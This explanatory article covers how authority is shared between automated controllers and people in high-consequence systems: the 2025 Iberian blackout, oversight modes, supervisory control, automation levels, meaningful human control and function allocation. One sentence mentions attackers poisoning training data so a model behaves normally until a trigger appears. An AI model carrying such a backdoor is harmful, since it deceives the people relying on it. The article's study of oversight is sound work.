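# Hybrid governance of high-consequence systems by automated control and human authority

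## What hybrid governance of a dangerous system involves

In hybrid governance, machines and people share the right to make decisions about a system, under rules that fix in advance who decides what. The term applies mainly to high-consequence systems, whose failure can kill people, cause widespread damage or do irreversible harm. Power grids, aircraft, reactors and weapons are familiar examples, and fleets of AI agents are a recent one. Machines usually act faster than people and tire less. People are accountable for the results and often better understand situations that the designers did not foresee. The rules have to settle who decides in routine operation, who decides in an emergency, and how authority passes between machines and people.

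### The electricity grid as an example

Control of a national grid is already divided this way. Protective relays disconnect equipment within a fraction of a second, without anyone's approval, when voltage or current leaves a set range. Control-room operators monitor and adjust power flows. After a failure, engineers decide which lines and plants to reconnect, and in what order. If the failure is large enough, ministers decide whose needs come first.

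Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The grid had oscillated twice in the half hour before the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts from the official investigation that operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. The lost plants had been absorbing reactive power, the component of power that does no work but affects voltage, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The last link to France dropped at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first trip.

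Spanish grid operators manually switch shunt reactors, which are coils that lower voltage. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time.

Restoring power took Spain until about four the next morning. Engineers restarted some areas using plants that can start without outside power and supplied others from France and Morocco. Several of the local restarts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2025), the government's statement that day, reports that the National Security Council met meanwhile and that officials reduced air traffic as a precaution. A day later the cabinet released three days' worth of strategic petroleum reserves for generators that might need fuel,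 according to La Moncloa's *Electricity crisis* (2025).

### Four modes of oversight

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) use "hybrid governance architecture" to mean a structured combination of machine capability and human judgement. They write about embodied AI (robots, drones and other AI systems that act physically) in critical infrastructure. They want these systems to act by themselves only within limits that people have set and can enforce. They distinguish four modes of oversight and attach conditions to each.

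| Mode | What the person does | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing at the time; the machine acts within preset safety limits and has a fallback | Routine operation, or stabilisation within milliseconds where people are too slow, provided the design itself assures safety |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Steady operation and predictive maintenance, where the machine might misread an anomaly |
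| Human in the loop | Approves a high-impact action before the machine carries it out | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, and other decisions where an error could do major harm |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds at which the machine must refer a decision upwards | Crises and disaster recovery, where the trade-offs call for political, legal and ethical accountability |

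A machine with a human "on the loop" carries on if the person does nothing, while one with a human "in the loop" waits. The right choice between them therefore depends on whether unchecked action or inaction would be worse when the supervisor is slow or absent.

Being in command differs from the other roles because someone has to choose the limits even for a relay that no one supervises. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise treat the modes as complementary parts of one system, which may switch between them or run several at once. The Spanish grid ran a version of all four modes on the same day.

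They also set a general condition, drawn from international standards on the controllability of AI. More autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the machine, interrupt it and take control in time, and where they keep authority over high-consequence and strategic decisions. The first mode is hard to reconcile with this condition because nobody can interrupt a device that finishes its work in milliseconds, so its safety depends entirely on design and testing.

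### Why not full automation, or a simple override?

Sharma and Pursiainen reject two simpler arrangements, which are to automate everything or to let the machine run and give somebody a stop button.

One argument against full automation is that engineers build AI systems to handle variation that past data can represent, and crises often fall outside it. When a system has no adequate rule for the conditions it faces, it may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat its earlier response or behave erratically. Infrastructures also depend on one another, especially on electricity and communications, so an error in one can spread far beyond it. An attacker can also corrupt training data so that a model works normally until a trigger appears.

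A bare override, such as a stop button, fails because it leaves the hardest decision to a person when they are least fit to make it. Under stress and information overload, people misjudge more often, their attention narrows and they tolerate less complexity. AI support can add to the overload by sending more alerts than anyone can read.

The Iberian blackout supports both points, although the automated systems involved were relays, not AI. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to rebalance the grid, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had prepared mainly for falling frequency and the blackout was caused by rising voltage. Operators controlled the shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but ran out of time.

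It is less clear how far the event was a surprise. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. But EPRG, an energy policy group at Cambridge, insists in its slides (2026) that the rise in voltage was not unexpected, and the expert panel itself found root causes much like those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. Some of what looks like systemic surprise was probably a known hazard that the responsible bodies had prepared for badly. One of the panel's remedies was to put the shunt reactors under automatic control, which shifts more of the control from people to machines.

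The argument that no model can anticipate every crisis also has a gap, because a person may not do better in the same crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that neither models nor people suffice alone, and they argue for involving people because people can interpret context, weigh values and reframe a problem. They support this with the literature on crises but do not test the four modes against one another. In Spain people did improvise successfully, but they had hours to do it, so available time seems to matter at least as much as novelty.

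### Supervisory control

Engineers called much of this supervisory control long before anyone applied the term to modern AI. In supervisory control, a person directs a machine that does the detailed controlling. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as one or more operators setting initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The computer closes the loop by measuring the result of each action and correcting the next one, as a thermostat does. The name comes from office work, where a supervisor gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

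Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

- Planning: deciding what the computer should control, towards which goals, and when to shut it down.
- Teaching, or instructing: turning the plan into a program or settings.
- Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
- Intervening: breaking into the loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
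- Learning: drawing on experience to plan better next time.

These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjustment repeat quickly, intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and learning feeds into planning over long intervals. A later list by Sheridan, published by HFES, the professional society for human factors research, adds diagnosis as a sixth function, between monitoring and intervening. The addition makes sense because the many layers of a complex system make it very hard to find out what state it is in during a breakdown, even though the supervisor benefits from not seeing most of them in normal operation.

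The division of work between person and machine also changes with the state of the system. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic safeguards insert boron rods or inject coolant when conditions become extreme. Operators then take the follow-up actions, and they handle less threatening faults on their own. The stated reason for leaving the rest to people was that engineers could not write equations for what counts as good performance in a non-routine situation. That judgement concerned the computers of 1984, and its comparison of human and machine abilities is now more outdated than its point that it is hard to specify what one wants in a crisis.

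In these terms, much of what went wrong in Spain was in planning and teaching. Under the rules at the time, renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive and active power, so they did not respond to voltage. At some plants, the overvoltage protection was set to trip below the required limits, and some of it tripped immediately when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. People had made those choices months or years earlier, and closer monitoring at 12:33 could not have undone them.

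### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced the classic ten-level scale of how automated a system is. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time, or acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle of the scale was the useful part, because fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist and engineers needed a way to describe partial automation.

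A machine can do one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The paper offers the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and stresses that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. If the analysis is automated, for example, the analyst's job becomes checking the machine's conclusions.

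Weapons are the clearest example of how a single autonomy rating can hide which functions are automated. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person picks the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its movement and trigger are not autonomous. The two might have a similar average "level of autonomy", but that average would not show who chooses the target and who fires, which is what most people want to know.

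The Spanish grid also combines different degrees of automation, so calling it "semi-automated" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone fix it. A relay carries out all four stages. For the shunt reactors, instruments supplied the voltage readings, but a person had to decide to switch and start the switching. For small rooftop solar systems, even the first stage was largely missing, because grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

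### Authority, ability and responsibility

Whether a person is in charge depends on authority, ability and responsibility as well as on which stage the person handles. Authority is the recognised right to decide or to overrule. Ability is having the means to do so, including skill, information and time. Responsibility is the duty to see that things go well and the liability to blame if they do not. In a sound design, nobody holds authority they lack the ability to use or answers for an outcome they had no authority over.

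Designers often break this rule with good intentions, by declaring that the human always has the last word. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether "the human must have final authority over the automation" is correct depends on context. Their example is a car whose driver has not noticed that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. If the two recognitions fail independently, then:

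- a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *n* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *n*.

Since drivers do not always respond, *r* is below one and automatic braking prevents more accidents than warnings. If drivers heeded four warnings in five, warnings would prevent only four-fifths of the accidents that braking could. Both designs produce false alarms equally often when the road is safe, but an unneeded warning is a nuisance, while unneeded braking can get the car hit from behind. The case for giving the machine authority therefore depends on how rarely it detects danger where there is none. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to hold a person responsible merely because that person had full authority, when there was almost no time to use it.

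Authority can also be unclear between people. NERC, North America's grid reliability body, concluded in its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that the organisations running the grid had interpreted their functions, responsibilities, authorities and capabilities differently. Such differences can go unnoticed until someone needs to give an order that another party might refuse. In the US Department of Energy's *Electric System Working Group Technical Conference* (2003), Michael Calimano of the New York grid operator wanted regional coordinators to have authority to order emergency actions in real time, and procedures to be spelled out well beforehand. Spain's civil protection system had such a rule in 2025. When Andalusia, Extremadura and Madrid formally requested emergency level 3, the national government took over managing the emergency there.

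A written rule of this kind establishes who holds authority, but not whether the holder can use it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. That operator is still in the loop by any definition. Philosophers writing about meaningful human control have tried to describe what is missing with two conditions. Tracking concerns whether the system follows human reasons, and tracing concerns whether its conduct leads back to someone who understands it.

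One question about any hybrid arrangement is whether the person has enough time, information and understanding to exercise the authority assigned to them. The other is whether that will still be true after the machine has done nearly all the work for years, when the person has had little practice and may be watching far more machines than at the start.

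## What makes human control meaningful

The idea of meaningful human control grew out of a problem about blame. Under such control, a system follows the relevant human reasons, and someone can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine does harm, people usually blame the operator if it worked as specified and the manufacturer if it did not. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), traces both judgements to the principle that responsibility requires control. To be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. An operating manual passes control from maker to user because it lists what the device will do.

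A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, estimates how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to choose later routes. The rover falls into a hole, though no command from the operator on Earth led it there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover chose its route partly from data it had gathered on Mars, which the programmer never saw. Neither person had enough control to deserve blame, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. It is also not always possible for an expert to check every decision, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist to confirm its results.

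In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

Some accidents have always been nobody's fault, and society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. The new worry is that such accidents will become more common as learning machines take over more decisions. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling an unpredictable device without proper warning. This concession is more important than it looks because it shifts the question of fault from the accident to the earlier decision to put the machine to use.

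### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. British ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence nevertheless held that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire on the basis of its own sensors, provided its control system properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing. It proposed three requirements:

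- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects.
- Action: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

These apply to every individual attack. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

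The phrase "meaningful human control" became less precise as diplomats took it up in UN talks on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack, and these meanings allow very different weapons. For example, the crew of a ship with an automatic anti-missile gun control the system because they decide when and where to switch it on, but they do not approve each shot.

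### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a philosophical theory of such control. The theory draws on the free will debate, in which philosophers have long argued about what sort of control makes a person responsible. It builds on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can ask which combinations of people and machines preserve responsibility, whereas someone who thinks responsibility requires a special human power to escape causation may have to conclude that handing any decision to a machine destroys it.

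The particular theory they adapt is by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a responsible person has "guidance control" over an action. This has two parts:

- The process that leads to the action is moderately responsive to reasons. In a fair range of circumstances, it would pick up strong reasons to act differently and lead the person to act on them.
- The process is the person's own.

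An agoraphobic fails the test of responsiveness if they see someone in trouble in the street and agree that helping would be right, but cannot go out. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose that method.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They test the people and the machine together for responsiveness to reasons, which becomes the tracking condition, and for ownership, which becomes the tracing condition.

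### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make "responds" precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a weapon has to detect whether children are at a target. It tracks that fact if two things are true:

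- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

A good record is not enough to establish this. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies well. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to rely on it, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking requires a system to detect the relevant facts and to change its behaviour when those facts change what people have reason to do. For example, a strike must not go ahead once the grounds for it have gone. Probabilistic systems can meet this requirement, but the theory does not specify how reliable they must be, so someone has to decide.

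Engineers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition and still be used for wrongful ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that brings a military advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it serves the commander's reasons, and that the commander is culpable.

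### Tracing

To meet the tracing condition, a system needs at least one person, among those who design or use it, who satisfies both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

A drunk driver is unfit to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Tracing responsibility for the loss of the Mars rover in the same way shifts attention from the choice of route to the decision to send a rover that would learn on arrival. Anyone who made that decision knowing the risks can be held responsible.

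The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but, for lack of training, overrate the weapon. Nobody acts in bad faith and the organisation has the knowledge it needs, but a responsibility gap remains. This may be the paper's most practical result, because an organisation can look for such a gap before anything goes wrong.

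Users also have duties. Before relying on a collision-avoidance system, a pilot should find out, or have someone else find out, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers in turn have a duty to the pilot to build a system that people can inspect.

But tracing may lead to someone too remote to blame. The designer of a faulty system may have left the company years ago and had no way to foresee the accident. Blaming the designer could then be as unfair as blaming the nearest operator, the injustice that critics call the moral crumple zone.

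This objection has some decent replies. Drunk drivers are responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though they did not foresee which one, because they could foresee that kind of harm. A manager who chose to deploy the system can also satisfy the tracing condition, so the trace need not end with the designer. And Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify who is to blame.

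These replies work less well for machines that keep learning. If Matthias is right that nobody can predict such a machine, perhaps nobody understands its possible effects well enough to satisfy the condition. In that case, the theory implies that the machine is outside meaningful human control. This doesn't identify anyone to blame, but it is a reason to restrict what the machine can learn or where it can operate.

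The phrase "in a position to understand" is also rather broad, because it includes a manager who could have understood the manual but never opened it. Blaming that manager for negligence is fair only if the manual was intelligible and the manager had time to read it.

### Why a button is not enough, and may not be necessary

If the weapons operator who approves strikes by reflex would press the button whatever the screen showed, their reasons do not affect the outcome, and the system does not track them. If the operator also has no idea how the system picks targets, its actions do not trace back to the operator's understanding. Someone else in the chain might satisfy both conditions, but the operator's button press would still contribute nothing to human control.

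A system can also meet both conditions with nobody at the controls. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders can keep enough control over a weapon that attacks without an operator if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying it. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control does not have to be close to the event in time or space.

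However, they doubt that present procedures are good enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the people monitoring it are trained. Commanders may not know all this even if a rule requires them to.

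This account is therefore more permissive than Article 36's, which requires a human act to start every attack. Two governments could endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a weapon may fire by itself. In much of a power grid, people control protective relays only through the relays' settings, so only the more permissive account is workable there.

### Whose reasons count

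The tracking condition refers to "relevant" human reasons, but the people around a machine often want different things. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the scale of proximity on which Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio placed these reasons. Proximal reasons concern how to carry out a task and belong to people close to the machine, such as a driver who wants to overtake. Distal reasons concern why to adopt a strategy and include the values and norms of society, such as the wish for safe roads.

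A driver who is late for work may want to break the speed limit, and an automated car cannot satisfy both the driver and the legislators who set the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the car should follow the public authority's traffic rules and possibly disregard the driver's personal interpretation of them. They accept that this is a moral judgement their definition does not settle. People can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it, so an engineer cannot get the answer from the theory alone. Someone with the authority to rank the reasons has to do so first, and others may contest the ranking as they would any political decision.

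Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting. The late driver's impatience is a motivating reason to speed but hardly a normative one. According to Veluwenkamp, others in the debate have mostly had something like motivating reasons in mind, but meaningful control requires a system to track normative ones.

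That seems right for the impatient driver, but it creates a difficulty in the case of the unlawful attack. The weapon would now fail the tracking condition, because there was no good reason for the attack, yet the commander is plainly to blame. A defender could reply that tracing is enough to justify the blame, but tracking would then matter less in assigning responsibility.

Veluwenkamp also points out that if tracking helps to determine who is responsible, normative reasons must be relative to the agent, meaning that different people can have different ones. Many consequentialists deny this, because they think a good outcome gives everyone the same reason to promote it. If they are right, a machine that follows one person's normative reasons follows everyone's, and tracking cannot help to identify who is responsible. This probably matters more to philosophers than to grid engineers, who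 need a defensible statement of what the machine should respond to whichever view is correct.

### From theory to design

Critics have said from the start that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide design. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it still has no universally accepted definition, and that people who agree on the ideal disagree about how to apply it. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative. It would mean rigorously testing autonomous weapons and the people responsible for them, then letting the machines do the tasks they do better than people. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised at a distance. That may be true, but a concept broad enough to include a proposed alternative lends some support to the charge of vagueness.

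A more useful reply is to say what designers should build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties:

- The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays within it. In the car industry, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system can work. The moral version also covers what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure someone, but that is outside its moral domain.
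- People and machines have compatible representations, meaning that their models of the task, the surroundings and each other fit together. If the driver believes the car is in control and the car's software treats the driver as being in control, nobody is steering.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to human decisions. The forward link means that people who make morally significant decisions about the system know at the time that they are responsible for them. The backward link means that investigators can start from an outcome and readily find the decisions behind it.

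Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their four properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, not through experiments. They consider each property necessary but do not claim that the four together are sufficient. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the case.

The demand for links goes further than the original tracing condition, which is met if a suitable person exists. The links also require records that let others find that person. Records matter because of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people and several interacting devices contribute to an outcome, each person can blame somebody else.

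Calvert's framework covers the whole organisation around a machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest to the machine. Designers, trainers and the physical surroundings are further out, followed by regulators, government and society. The analyst asks who at each level can influence the machine and how they can improve that influence after a failure. "Distal updating" is deliberate change from outside, such as a software update or retraining. "Proximal updating" is what the user or the machine learns on the job.

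Calvert counts learning by both users and machines as a way to increase meaningful control. This is convincing for users, but for machines it conflicts with Matthias's argument that learning during operation is what takes control away from people. A machine's changes to itself would presumably need at least as much checking as an update from the manufacturer. The framework also includes redundancy (backup safeguards), which the earlier theory lacked. It helps less with tracking, which Calvert admits is harder to capture. Calvert does not test whether systems built this way fail less often.

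### An example: cutting off a district

Suppose a grid company installs a controller that can disconnect a district when it calculates that a much larger area would otherwise lose power. It acts within half a second, without human approval.

The relevant reasons include preventing the larger blackout, cutting off as few people as possible and protecting those who need electricity to stay alive. Engineers can test for tracking by varying the facts and checking whether the controller's choice changes with them. For example, they can check whether it leaves every district connected when the disturbance would die out by itself, and whether it chooses another district when the local hospital's backup generator is out of service. A controller that ranks districts only by their usual consumption fails the hospital test. It could also fail on a sunny afternoon, when rooftop panels turn a district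 into a net supplier of power and cutting it off makes the shortage worse. Tests on winter evenings would never reveal this fault, just as photographs of wolves in snow did not reveal the fault in the classifier.

Residents will object to losing power, especially if the same district is always cut off. The controller cannot satisfy everyone, so a public body should hear objections and then set the order of disconnection in advance. Residents who still think the order is unfair will know whom to challenge.

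Tracing requires someone who both understands how the controller chooses and accepts that the public may blame them for the choice. Suppose the supplier's engineers know about the problem with rooftop panels but assume the grid company has allowed for it. The company's head of operations accepts responsibility but believes the controller measures actual flows. Neither the engineers nor the head of operations meets the condition, though a frank conversation between them before the purchase could have fixed this.

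The four properties turn these points into things that an auditor could check:

| Property | What the grid company needs | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Written limits on which disturbances justify a cut, which sites are exempt and how long a cut may last before a person reviews it | The limits cover voltage and frequency but omit hospitals |
| Compatible representations | Controller data that match the real grid, and screens that show operators whether the controller is active and which district is next | Operators believe the controller is off during maintenance, but it is on |
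| Ability, authority and responsibility | Operators who can switch the controller off beforehand and reconnect the district afterwards, but who do not answer for the half second in between | The company blames the operator on shift for not stopping the cut |
| Links to human decisions | Officials who know that approving the order decides who loses power, and a log that connects each cut to the readings, the software version and the approval | The log records only that a circuit breaker opened |

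An approval step would probably not help. An operator with two seconds to confirm the cut could not check any of this, and the delay might cause the grid to collapse. A controller that acts alone can be under more meaningful human control than one that must wait for approval, provided that people have done the preparation and keep it up to date.

### Measuring meaningful control

If meaningful control comes in degrees, measuring it would help. Most attempts so far concern cars. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which drivers have to supervise. They searched the transcripts for mentions of a driving task, such as braking or changing lane, close to words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

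Suryana and colleagues found that the car had failed to track drivers' reasons in all 37 passages where the drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of the drivers in those 13 passages felt safe because they were ready to take over, and one thought the car was the better driver. Feeling safe is therefore poor evidence that a car tracks its driver's reasons. The study cannot show much more than that, because it drew both the feeling and the judgement about tracking from the same remarks.

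For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues recorded both what drivers did and what they reported. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited at Delft University of Technology, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. They had no pedals and steered at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour along 1.4 kilometres of rural road, overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the system might behave unsafely.

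Each participant drove four runs in each of two modes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the software both apply force to the steering wheel all the time, so the driver can feel what the software is doing.
- In traded control, the software steers until the driver pushes hard enough to take over completely, and it begins to resume about a second after the driver eases off.

After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. George and colleagues based five of the statements on the four properties, leaving out the moral operational design domain because it was the same in both modes.

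Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, used a lower maximum force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they felt more in control.

The ratings matched the behaviour poorly. George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships between the two, and the data confirmed one, that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the software pushed against each other. Another was statistically significant in the opposite direction, with drivers who reacted more slowly reporting more control. After a standard correction for making 15 tests, the confirmed result would still be significant but the reversed one would not, so the reversal may be chance.

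If slower reactions do go with a stronger feeling of control, that is puzzling, because one would expect a person in control to react quickly. Complacency might explain it, but that fits badly with shared control having both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. George and colleagues suggest that a large, late correction may feel more like being in control than a small, early one.

Two other results show that the ratings could be misleading. Drivers sometimes felt that the car understood them, although the software followed a fixed path and did not adapt to anyone. They also felt quite responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they had to intervene. A manufacturer could probably raise both scores with smoother steering and firmer instructions, without giving drivers more control.

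The experiment had 24 similar participants and asked one question for each concept, so it could easily have missed weaker relationships, and the 13 predictions with no clear result remain unresolved. It also covered only the driver. Other researchers have tried to score the tracing condition, in a firefighting game with robots and in a model of how much each person involved with an automated car can influence it. In a direct test of the backward link, investigators would start from a crash and try to find the people whose decisions led to it.

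## How decisions are divided between people and machines

The conditions for meaningful human control leave open whether a person or a machine should make a given decision. Engineers call this problem function allocation, and their best-known answer is a list from 1951.

### The Fitts list

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report that year on the future of air traffic control. It compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*:

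- People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning from cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement.
- Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

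Designers who take the list literally automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Several entries are now out of date, since computers beat people at storing information and at recognising many kinds of patterns. Fitts and his colleagues expected something like this and warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

Even an up-to-date list would face a deeper objection, that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Parasuraman and colleagues had already stressed this point. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that because people have to adapt their skills and routines, designers should ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

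That is good advice, but someone still has to decide which tasks the machine may do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list because it captures the main pattern in automation, that people automate what machines do better. But they treat it as a theory that explains past allocations, not as a guide to engineering decisions, so they concede a good deal to the critics.

Other ways of allocating tasks cause similar problems with the leftover work. Inagaki (2018) describes allocation by cost, in which people do whatever is too expensive to automate. They can end up with a monotonous set of unrelated tasks, and may wrongly assume that the machine is handling one of them.

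### The criteria now in use

Current proposals pay less attention to general abilities and more to the particular decision. Five criteria come up repeatedly:

- Time available. A person cannot usefully approve an action that has to happen within milliseconds.
- Cost of error. The more harm a wrong decision can do, the more a second check is worth.
- Reversibility. If someone can undo an action cheaply, a person can review it afterwards instead of beforehand.
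- Novelty. A machine's past record is weak evidence about a case unlike those it has handled.
- Value judgement. Some decisions, such as which district loses power first, have no correct answer that a machine could learn from data.

These criteria can conflict. A cascading grid failure may be new, costly and hard to reverse, which favours having a person decide, but it may also spread too fast for a person to respond. People usually resolve this by making the value judgement beforehand and having the machine apply it.

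Sharma and Pursiainen apply similar criteria to whole sectors of infrastructure. Their entry for energy covers inspection drones, not protective relays.

| Sector and typical machines | Usual oversight | Oversight when more is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: drones and robots that inspect pylons, pipelines and wind farms | Human on the loop or in the loop | Human in command during large outages |
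| Transport: autonomous vehicles, drones and ships | Human on the loop | Human in the loop or in command in emergencies |
| Water and digital infrastructure: robots that inspect pipes, dams and cables | Human on the loop | Human in the loop if an intervention affects safety or service |
| Health: delivery robots, monitoring and surgical robots | Human in the loop | Human in command for strategic or ethically sensitive decisions |
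| Food: robots that spray, weed and harvest | Human on the loop | Human in the loop if failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh environments: orbital, planetary and subsea robots | Human out of the loop or on the loop | Human in command for mission-level choices |

Space robots get the most autonomy because signal delays and the inability to send people make close supervision impossible, not because their mistakes are minor. The table therefore mixes what is desirable with what is feasible. Its sectors are also coarse, so the same default of human approval applies to a robot that assists in surgery and one that carries hospital linen, although requiring approval makes little sense for carrying linen.

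### A rule for referring a case to a person

For a single decision, a simple comparison of costs shows how several of the criteria interact. Let *m* be the probability that the machine gets the case wrong, *h* the probability that a person does, *C* the cost of an error, *D* the cost of the delay and *R* the cost of the review itself. The machine should refer the case to a person when:

(*m* − *h*) × *C* > *D* + *R*

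The left side is the harm that a person can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the price of asking.

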